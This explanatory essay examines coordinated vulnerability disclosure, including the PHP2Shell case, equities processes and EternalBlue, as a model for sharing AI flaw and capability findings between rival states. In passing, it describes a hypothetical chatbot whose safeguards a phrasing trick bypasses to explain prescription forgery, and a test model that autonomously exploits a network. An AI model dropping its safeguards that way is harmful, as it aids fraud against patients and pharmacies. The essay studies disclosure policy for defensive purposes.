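# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for sharing AI capability findings between rival states

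## What vulnerability disclosure is, and the three kinds of finding AI produces

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of privately reporting a security flaw in software or hardware to those who can fix it, then publishing it later, either by agreement or when a deadline expires. Security researchers and software companies developed it over about three decades, largely through disputes. It addresses the problem that warning people about a dangerous discovery also alerts those who would use it to harm them.

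People who build and test AI now make several kinds of dangerous discoveries. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is an obvious model to consider for handling them, but it is much less clear that it would work between rival governments.

### One bug, from discovery to patch

A company might sell clinics appointment-booking software that sets aside memory for a patient's surname of up to 64 characters. If the programmers forgot to make it check the length, a longer name spills into neighbouring memory, and a carefully composed one can contain instructions that the clinic's server then carries out. A flaw like this in software or hardware, which an attacker can use, is called a vulnerability. Software that uses the flaw, here by sending the right few hundred characters, is called an exploit. Researchers often write harmless exploits, called proofs of concept, to show that a flaw is real.

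Suppose a student notices the problem. She is the finder, and the booking company is the vendor because it makes the product and can repair it. If the company doesn't answer her emails, she can go to a coordinator, who passes reports between finders and vendors. One of the best-known coordinators is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988.

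For now the flaw is a zero-day: a vulnerability that the maker of the product does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. (People use the term so loosely that CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), prefers to do without it.)

The student and the company agree that she will say nothing about the flaw until a set date, a period called the embargo. Meanwhile the programmers write a patch, a change to the code that makes it check the length of the name. On the agreed date, the company releases the patch and both sides publish a description of the flaw. The clinics then have to install the patch, and a clinic that doesn't is worse off than before, because attackers can read the description too. A clinic that can't install it immediately might switch off online booking for a week as a mitigation, which is any measure that reduces the harm, whether or not it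 removes the cause.

CERT/CC reduces this process to two questions that everyone who knows about the flaw keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". The same questions apply to AI, but they are difficult to answer.

### How the practice came about

In the early 1990s, details of vulnerabilities circulated mainly on closed mailing lists of experts. Bugtraq, which began in 1993, was an open list where people could post the full details of a flaw, often with a working exploit. Supporters called this full disclosure. One of them, Rauch, whose company ran the list, argued in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) that secrecy mostly kept defenders uninformed, because quiet reporting wrongly assumed that the honest finder was the first to discover the flaw. Attackers sometimes had an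 exploit for months or years before the vendor heard of the problem. Even when the vendor heard first, exploits tended to appear before the patch.

Rauch acknowledged that publishing flaws also helped people who would misuse them. But he noted that attackers had hit relatively few of the millions of machines vulnerable to a recently published flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server. He added that many people who posted to Bugtraq told the vendor first and gave it time to respond, so the compromise that later became standard was already common.

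In 2000, people tried to write that habit down. In June a hacker who used the name Rain Forest Puppy published a policy for how finders and vendors should deal with each other. In October CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would normally publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, but would not distribute exploits. It set a deadline because finders who saw no responsible route to publication often felt that they had to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

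In 2001, worms such as Code Red and Nimda did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, blamed the publication of exploit details, which he called "information anarchy", in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He had good evidence that published exploits had helped, since the worms used the same techniques that researchers had published and, in some cases, the same file names and code. But he also reported that vendors had released the patches long before, sometimes by as much as a year, and that few people had installed them. Culp took this as a further reason to keep exploit details quiet, but it is at least as good a reason to think that the problem was getting patches installed. The next month, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2001), accusing Microsoft of leading an effort to restrict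 the free flow of vulnerability information.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes four options for handling a vulnerability: tell nobody, tell only the vendor's own customers, tell the public enough to protect itself while holding back technical details such as exploit code, or tell everyone everything. Culp was in effect arguing for the third option once a patch was ready, which is close to what many of his opponents already did.

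For years, people called private reporting "responsible disclosure", which made the discussion hostile because it implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Vendors said that about finders who published before a patch was ready, and finders said it about vendors who took too long. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Microsoft replaced that name with the current one but changed little of the substance. Finders would still report privately and wait, but if attackers were already using the flaw, the finder and vendor might publish early and together.

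The international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain two standards for vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how a vendor should receive reports and tell users about fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers the steps in between, from checking a report to developing the remedy. CERT/CC's guide is longer and more practical, and CERT/CC keeps revising it online.

Government agencies also advise vendors on disclosure. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, together with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It recommends that vendors accept reports whatever the finder's nationality, except from parties under sanctions. It also warns, in line with Rauch's view, that a long embargo does not necessarily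 reduce risk, because someone malicious may find the same flaw independently.

### Three kinds of finding

People who talk about "AI and vulnerabilities" may mean any of three things, and different people can act on each.

The most familiar kind is a vulnerability in ordinary software that somebody finds with the help of AI. A reporter with no coding experience demonstrated this in November 2026. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes using two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. He reported it as any other finder would. AI changes who can find such flaws and how fast, but the flaws are of the same sort as the surname bug. The plugin's developer can patch the flaw, and site owners can install the patch.

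The number of such findings may still upset the traditional arrangement between finders and maintainers. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, taught new members that vulnerability reports deserved special treatment. The finder supplied rare insight and kept it confidential, and in return the team owed a quick response and credit. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that neither the insight nor the confidentiality is worth much now, since maintainers and attackers can both run the same models. He thinks the ability to tell real flaws from false alarms is what is scarce.

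A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft supports his last point. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, fewer than one in twenty. The pilot counts against his view on confidentiality, however, because the companies still sent those reports privately, evidently thinking a head start was worth having. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes in open-source projects now protect less than they did, because AI agents can build working exploits from clues that are already public.

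An AI flaw, by contrast, is behaviour of an AI system that breaks its intended limits or purpose. Suppose the booking company adds a chat assistant built on a model rented from an AI developer. A patient discovers that an odd phrasing gets the assistant to drop its safeguards and explain how to forge a prescription. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and it is unclear whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that the programme that catalogues vulnerabilities worldwide reserves the word for weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, the secrecy of data, its correctness and the running of the system). The assistant has leaked no records and crashed no server. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability more loosely, as something that lets a person violate a security policy, even an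 unwritten one, and the instructions for forging a prescription might meet that definition.

Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term "flaw" to avoid the problem, but specified that a single mistake usually doesn't count as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report that it missed one email is nearly useless, whereas a simple method for getting any email past it is worth reporting.

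The AI developer could respond to the forged-prescription trick by retraining the model or filtering its answers, and the booking company could narrow what the assistant will discuss. The trick may also work on other developers' models, which *FLARE-AI* (2026) singles out as a reason software practice does not transfer directly. In an extreme case that CERT/CC once faced, researchers had shown that attackers can fool any image or text classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model bit by bit to reduce its errors. Gradient descent has no vendor to notify, and there was often no way to tell which products contained such a classifier.

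Even when it is obvious which company to tell, that company may not have invited the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that the policies covered flaws in the models themselves less consistently than conventional security problems.

That leaves the capability finding, which is evidence that a model can do something dangerous. Back to the clinic. An AI company is testing its next model before release, and the testers give it a copy of the clinic's network, some standard tools and the instruction to break in. Without further help it finds the surname bug, writes an exploit and gets through. The bug itself can go to the booking company as an ordinary report. What remains is the knowledge that this model can do this kind of thing, and no patch to the booking software makes any difference to that. Nothing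 in the model is broken, either. It did what the testers asked. (Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the real case that people now argue about.)

The AI company can hold the model back, restrict who uses it or train it to refuse such requests. Others can mostly just prepare. Hospitals and power companies can patch their software faster, for example, and governments can warn them. If the model had instead shown that it could help design a pathogen, public-health agencies and the firms that make DNA to order would be the ones preparing. A report that is more useful to them may also be more useful to people who want to use the capability, particularly if it includes the elicitation method (the prompts, tools or training that brought out the capability in testing).

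In real events, these kinds of finding occur together. Otto's plugin bug was an ordinary vulnerability, but a novice found it with free models in an afternoon, which is evidence of what those models can do. His article made that evidence public, however discreetly he handled the bug. OpenAI disclosed similar evidence on purpose in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which announced its policy for reporting flaws in other people's software and mentioned that its systems had already found zero-days there. A lab that sends a foreign software company a few hundred excellent bug reports in one week also reveals something about its models, whether it means to or not.

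### Who wants the flaw fixed

The disclosure debate was bad-tempered, but the people in it wanted flaws fixed, since anyone who wanted a flaw left open had no reason to report it. They disagreed about how long to wait before publishing and how much detail to include. Katie Moussouris wrote for Microsoft in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that vendors and finders were "on the same team", even when they disagreed. CERT/CC likewise advises vendors to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well.

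A state may want to keep a software flaw secret. If clinics that treat a rival's army officers use software with a bug that exposes patient records, an intelligence service that knows about the bug can keep reading the officers' records until somebody patches it. Some governments use an internal procedure called an equities process to decide whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report vulnerabilities to the state. A state could have the same reasons for keeping secret a way past the safeguards of a rival's AI system.

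A state has different reasons to keep quiet about a capability finding. The rival can't repair a model it doesn't control, and the news might show the rival how far behind it is or encourage it to build the same thing. But criminals who got hold of such a model could attack both countries, and the rival may be about to release a model with the same ability without ever having tested for it. So it's an open question what a state could usefully tell a rival about such a finding, and whether it would ever have good enough reason to.

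## How a software vulnerability gets from its finder to a public fix

The student who found the surname bug has only one company to tell, but her finding still goes through seven steps: discovery, private report, validation, fix, advance notice, publication and installation. At nearly every step, more people learn something an attacker could also use. A government that wanted to warn a rival would choose among the same kinds of message, so it matters what each one contains and who gets it.

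### From discovery to fix

When the student finds the flaw, she may be the only person who knows which product has it, roughly where it is and what to type to trigger it. The main danger is that somebody with worse intentions has already found it. She may also sell it, and some governments buy flaws or don't disclose the ones they find.

Her private report tells the booking company which version she tested and how to reproduce the problem, perhaps with a proof of concept. This is probably the most dangerous document in the process, since it contains what an attacker needs and no fix exists yet. Reports often fail for mundane reasons. The company may have no address for receiving them, or it may dispute them. Open Source Security (2026), a site about open-source software, describes companies that tried to pass a vulnerability off as an ordinary bug or lower its severity from critical to low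 because they had an economic incentive. Volunteers who maintain free software may panic. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for projects that use the programming language PHP, tells them to take a breath, because a report gives them a head start and does not mean a breach has happened.

During validation, the company tries to reproduce the flaw on its own machines, and it may write back to ask how the student had set hers up. In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, a paper prompted by two PHP flaws, Syed and Khan (2026) point out that a crash doesn't by itself show that an attacker could take over the machine, and that a flaw may appear in one configuration of a program but not in another. So a company can close a true report because it failed to reproduce the flaw, or spend a week investigating a false one.

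The programmers then write a patch and check that it neither breaks the product nor leaves another way in. Inside a company, few people need to know about the work, but open-source projects often write their code in public, where the fix can reveal the flaw. Some vendors ship a fix without saying what it's for, but Jericho (2026) warns in *Vulnerability embargos are dead* that researchers and criminals both study patches to find the flaws behind them.

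### Advance notice, publication and installation

If many other companies depend on the software, the vendor usually tells some of them before it tells the public. Distributors, which repackage software for their own customers, need time to prepare their versions. Hosting companies need time to test the patch, and security firms can write filters that block attacks on machines that don't have it yet. Microsoft has a standing programme that gives security companies advance notice. Recipients may get the patch or even a working exploit, and any recipient can leak what it receives.

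Syed and Khan designed a system that requires a person to approve the exact content and recipients of each of these messages. In their test, it accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. They wrote the requests themselves, so the result mainly shows that the software follows its own rules. They also concede that recipients can leak information they received legitimately, which an approval system can do little to prevent.

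The public notice states which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and where to get the fix. Publication goes wrong when it comes before the fix, or when the notice is so vague that the clinics don't realise it concerns them.

Installing the fix involves no new secret, but it's the only step that protects a patient's records. If the clinics run the software on their own servers, the booking company can do little to get the fix installed. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed.

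### Why finders set deadlines

The booking company gains little by fixing the flaw quickly. Programmers cost money, a break-in would mostly hurt the clinics and their patients, and nobody will blame the company for a flaw they haven't heard of. The student can only threaten to publish the flaw, and publishing would hurt the same patients, so the company may well bet that she won't.

If the finder announces a publication deadline at the start, the vendor has less to gain by delaying a fix. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline was an early example. The best-known deadline now is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products. According to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), a vendor has 90 days from the report before Project Zero publishes all the details. If the vendor fixes the flaw within that time, users get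 another 30 days to install the patch before the details are published. Project Zero added the 30 days in 2021 (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*).

Vendors believe Project Zero's threat to publish because it makes the same threat to all of them. If it made an exception for one vendor, the next would ask for the same, so it has a reason to publish even when publishing does more harm than good in that case. A vendor can request a grace period, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* has a column for such requests. Users are still the ones harmed when a vendor misses the date. A deadline only pressures a vendor that can fix the flaw and would rather fix it than see it published.

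On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the date the 90 days run out about a week after reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, was worried about how fixes pass from one company to another. A chip maker may fix its driver and give the fix to phone makers, but a phone remains vulnerable until its maker releases the update and its owner installs it. The early notice lets phone makers know that a fix may be coming.

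The trial was still running in November 2026. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists only a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October and a deadline of 28 January 2027. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, Willis said such entries wouldn't help attackers, because Project Zero would hold back the technical details until the deadline.

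Madhavapeddy argues, according to InfoQ, that AI agents can now build exploits from public clues. If so, naming a faulty component may help attackers more than it did in 2025. Still, saying only that a flaw exists, whose product it is in and when more details will follow is close to the least that one party can usefully tell another about a danger. A government that didn't want to hand over details could start with a message like that.

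### When many vendors share a flaw

Suppose the surname bug is in a free library for handling names that two hundred products use. The student, or more likely a coordinator, then has to run a multi-party disclosure, in which all the affected vendors prepare fixes under one embargo.

Just reaching vendors takes a lot of work. Cambridge security researchers who disclosed one flaw to many vendors wrote on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that one vendor wanted reports through its own web form, another through an outside company that handles rewards for finders, and others by email. Some operating-system maintainers used an encrypted mailing list.

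Keeping the secret is harder still. If each vendor is 99% likely to keep it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is about 90% with ten vendors, 37% with a hundred and 13% with two hundred. (The 99% is made up, but the chance falls quickly for any plausible number.) A single leak ends the embargo for everyone, because the products share the flaw and an attacker who learns of it from one vendor can use it against the other vendors' customers.

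A leak can happen without malice. Jericho describes vendors that receive the information and quickly commit a fix publicly, before the others are ready. The coordinator could leave such a vendor out, but then its customers would have no fix on the day of publication. The slowest vendor also wants a longer embargo, and each extra week gives everyone else another chance to leak the information.

### Telling skill from luck

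With so many ways to fail, it's hard to know whether a disclosure that went well did so because people handled it well. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, built a simple model to find out. They describe each case by six events:

- V: the vendor becomes aware of the flaw
- F: a fix is ready
- D: users have deployed the fix
- P: the public becomes aware of the flaw
- X: an exploit is public
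- A: somebody observes attacks

The vendor has to know about a flaw (V) before it can prepare a fix (F), and the fix has to exist before anyone can deploy it (D). These three events therefore allow only four combinations: vendor unaware, vendor aware, fix ready and fix deployed. The other three events can each have happened or not, which gives eight combinations, so the model has 4 × 8 = 32 states.

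CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* defines a history as an order in which all six events happen once each. There are 720 possible orders, 120 of which put V before F and F before D. The model also assumes that if the public learns of a flaw before the vendor does, the vendor learns next, and that if an exploit appears before the public knows about the flaw, the public learns next. Only 70 histories satisfy all of these rules.

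To estimate what luck alone would produce, the model treats every event that could come next as equally likely. Four events are possible at the start: V, P, X and A. Three of them lead to the vendor knowing before any attack, because news of the flaw or a public exploit soon reaches the vendor. The vendor is therefore ahead of the attackers by chance in three cases out of four. A fix is deployed before the public hears of the flaw in only one case in 27, because V, F and D must all come before both P and X. CERT/CC gives the two figures as 0.75 and 0.037.

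Householder and Spring then measure skill by how far a vendor's record improves on luck:

skill = (observed share − share expected by luck) / (1 − share expected by luck)

A score of 0 means the desired order happened as often as luck would produce it, and 1 means it happened every time. If a vendor hears about its flaws before attackers use them in 80% of cases, when luck would give 75%, it scores (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.2. A vendor that gets its fixes deployed before the public hears about the flaws in 30% of cases scores higher, at about 0.27, because luck would produce that order much less often.

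The best history for the surname bug is V, F, D, P, X, A. The student tells the company (V), which writes a patch (F) and installs it everywhere (D). Then the two sides publish (P), and by the time somebody releases an exploit (X) and somebody else tries it (A), no vulnerable copies remain. This exact order would occur by chance once in 384 cases. It's only realistic if the company runs the software for the clinics or can update it remotely. Otherwise P comes before D, because clinics have to hear about the patch before they can install it.

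Webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that a hosting company had seen attempts to exploit a flaw in the web-hosting software cPanel on 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any public warning or patch. Attacks came first in this case, and by early May ransomware gangs and botnet operators were breaking into cPanel servers at scale. For those servers, the fix was deployed too late. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* counts attacks before the vendor knows of the flaw among the quite bad outcomes, but they would happen in one case out of four if the order of events were left to chance.

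Real events aren't equally likely. Attackers ignore many flaws, and a flaw that nobody attacks never completes a history. A vendor whose products don't interest criminals could get a good score without deserving it. I would put more weight on changes in one vendor's score over time than on comparisons between vendors.

### Two flaws in PHP

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project fixed two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws could let an attacker without a password run code on a server. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP.

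One of the flaws had been known since 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking something, such as third-party PHP extensions. Nobody yet knew how to take over a server with the flaw, so work on it stalled and restarted for months, which is the sort of situation a deadline is meant for. The Foundation has since called the episode a structural failure (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

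AI made it urgent to fix the flaw. The security firm Calif reported the bugs on 11 August 2026. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, says that Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software and helps to fix them. Another security company, Wiz, independently found and reported both bugs in the same year. An attacker could have found them too, a risk that CISA warns about in its guidance on long embargoes.

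The finders and PHP's maintainers knew first. OpenAI's 21 October announcement, *Patch the Planet*, says that partners such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, helped prepare protections before disclosure. Distributors also received the patch early. Within the US government, OpenAI and its partners told CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Zorz. They also told partners in other countries. Almost every government would have wanted early notice, because servers in almost every country run PHP.

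The maintainers planned the release for Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several breaches of the embargo that Tuesday. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News and soon disappeared, but screenshots had already spread. The poster later claimed not to have known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

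Early on the Wednesday, before that release, the distributor Chainguard shipped the fix to its own customers. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while other users waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports of exploits, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. Amazon later reported exploit attempts dating back to 17 October, which supports Lorenc's case a little. But even if attackers already had an exploit, Chainguard protected its own customers by increasing the risk to other users.

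The leak also misinformed defenders. Daubois says that the rumours were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped against only one of the two flaws.

Some of them took websites offline. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). But on 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government.

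Users installed the patches as slowly as usual. The day after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Two days after the October patches, somebody made another serious PHP flaw public, and its fix was not due until 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The release that day closed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

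OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. The known dates support this, since Calif reported the flaws to the maintainers in August and Amazon first saw attacks on 17 October. In Householder and Spring's model, maintainers would learn of a flaw before attacks are seen three times in four by chance alone. But the attacks began before the maintainers finished the main fix on 18 October. The dates don't show whether the early attackers heard about the flaws from someone inside the embargo or found them independently.

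### OpenAI's five stages

Zorz describes a process that OpenAI proposed, based on the experience, for handling critical flaws in widely used software. First, maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, using frontier models to look for ways around the fix. Affected organisations then get a head start on their own preparations. Third, the responders bring in governments. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell a wider circle of distributors, hosting companies and operators. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

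Who hears about a flaw early depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only what its job requires, which might be a working exploit or network records that reveal an attack. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it or work on the fix stalls.

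A rival state's emergency response team could easily pass the first two tests, because it protects millions of machines and needs time to do it. It would presumably fail the third, since the people deciding would worry that it might share the flaw with its own intelligence service. The PHP case left open how long embargoes should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and OpenAI is still asking for advice on both questions.

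### More findings than people to fix them

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, an average of about 315 a day and more than double the total for all of 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed 622 vulnerabilities in a single monthly release. These figures don't separate the flaws that AI found from the rest, or the dangerous ones from the trivial, but AI probably had a lot to do with a jump of that size.

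Patch the Planet shows how quickly AI-assisted bug finding can create work for maintainers. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that in the first week the firm's engineers and OpenAI's models found hundreds of bugs, proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Trail of Bits acknowledges that maintainers already have to sort real vulnerabilities from plausible false ones. OpenAI therefore has engineers check the findings before maintainers see them, and the work on each project begins by consulting its maintainer.

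A small group of volunteers and contractors receives PHP's vulnerability reports. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, says that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before the team decides whether it is a vulnerability. Many reports turn out not to describe one. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, says that fixing the issues in these reports still makes PHP sturdier and prevents more reports about the same thing, but the reports take a lot of time.

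This makes it harder to decide how long an embargo should last. If several teams with similar models can find the same flaw within months, 90 days is a long time to keep it secret. But PHP's maintainers needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release, even with a great deal of help, and the main fix changed 390 files. A shorter deadline would have forced them to publish without a fix or to release one they had tested less.

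More money would help. The PHP Foundation has asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work, and in September it took on Daniel Scherzer for a short time to work through the backlog of less serious problems. When the embargo broke in October, Scherzer pushed the emergency fixes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

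## How governments decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret

The people who reported the PHP flaws wanted them fixed, but an intelligence agency might have preferred to use them. Suppose an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA), rather than a student, had found the surname bug. The NSA spies on foreign governments and also helps protect American government systems. It could use the bug to spy on a rival, but if American clinics use the same booking software, their patients' records stay exposed as long as the NSA keeps the bug secret.

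The United States was one of the earliest and heaviest users of zero-days for spying and disruption, according to Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*. They add that some of the flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor. Somebody has to settle such cases, and that is the job of an equities process. (An "equity" here is an agency's stake in the decision.)

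### Who decides in Washington and London

The US government wrote its first Vulnerabilities Equities Process in 2010, and the White House revived it in 2014. It stayed mostly secret until November 2017, when the Trump administration published a 14-page charter.

Under the charter, an agency must submit any flaw it finds that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the flaw to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, technical experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to reach a consensus. If they can't, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

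Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, plus the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. The board seeks consensus and, failing that, decides by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the vendor should learn of it within seven business days where possible. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

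The charter's criteria fall into four groups. The first is defensive, and for the surname bug its questions would include how many clinics use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the bug and whether clinics would install a patch. The second covers what intelligence the bug would produce and whether the agencies could get it some other way. The last two cover how the government's relations with industry and with other countries would change if people learned that it had known about the bug.

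The default is to disclose, unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter has no formula for weighing intelligence gains against risks to patients, so the decision depends heavily on who takes part. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who insisted, when the charter was published, that the default had required sacrifices: "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities."

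The agencies also have options between telling the vendor and telling nobody. They can advise selected organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, tell allied governments at a classified level, limit the government's own use of the flaw, or inform the vendor indirectly. Protective advice that doesn't reveal the flaw could most easily be extended to a rival, although this part of the charter was presumably written for American companies.

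The charter makes exceptions to its default for agreements with foreign governments or private companies, which can restrict what the US government may disclose. An agency that buys the use of an exploit under a confidentiality contract may therefore have little to submit for review. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid for a way into a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

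Only one year's count is public. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new that year and 10 were reconsidered from earlier years, so repeat reviews sometimes change the decision. The intelligence agencies don't know how many of the 39 have been patched because they don't collect that information.

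The number of vulnerabilities the government kept is still secret, so the 39 it disclosed in 2023 could be nearly all of the total or a small fraction of it. Congress's intelligence committees get a fuller classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. That classified report must include how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they excluded from it.

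Britain published its own process in November 2018. Its default is also to disclose, and officials review each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year. It differs mainly in who takes part. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first and passes hard cases to a board at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs an oversight committee above the board. No commerce or finance ministry has a standing seat, so the defensive side depends heavily on one part of GCHQ arguing with another. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office provides outside oversight, which the American process lacks. British officials can also exempt flaws that an ally has already considered and shared with them. China has no comparable published procedure for weighing disclosure against secrecy.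 It requires vendors to report flaws to the state.

### EternalBlue

The best-known vulnerability that a government kept secret was in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. The NSA's exploit for it, EternalBlue, let an attacker run code on another machine without a password or any mistake by the machine's user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years.

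A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained a collection of NSA tools and began releasing them in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it realised what it had lost, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the NSA's exploits. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military used the same exploit in NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive cyberattack in history.

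Earlier disclosure would not necessarily have prevented the damage, since the patch had been available for 59 days before WannaCry and many organisations hadn't installed it. It would have helped mainly by giving them years to install the patch and replace old machines that had the flaw. Meanwhile, the NSA had used the flaw to gather intelligence for several years, but outsiders can't judge what that intelligence was worth. Herr and Schneier (2017) want governments to disclose more, but they accept in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that a modern intelligence agency needs access to some vulnerabilities.

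Dark Reading (2017) describes the charter as a response to demands for government openness that grew after the Shadow Brokers' leaks, and The Washington Times (2017) connects the charter with the attacks that followed the leaks.

A rival can also learn of a secret flaw by being attacked with it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had begun using variants of NSA tools in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the China-linked group might have captured the tools during an American attack and rebuilt them.

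### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. The usual measure of this risk is the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else independently finds the same vulnerability. Two studies in 2017 tried to estimate this rate and reached different conclusions.

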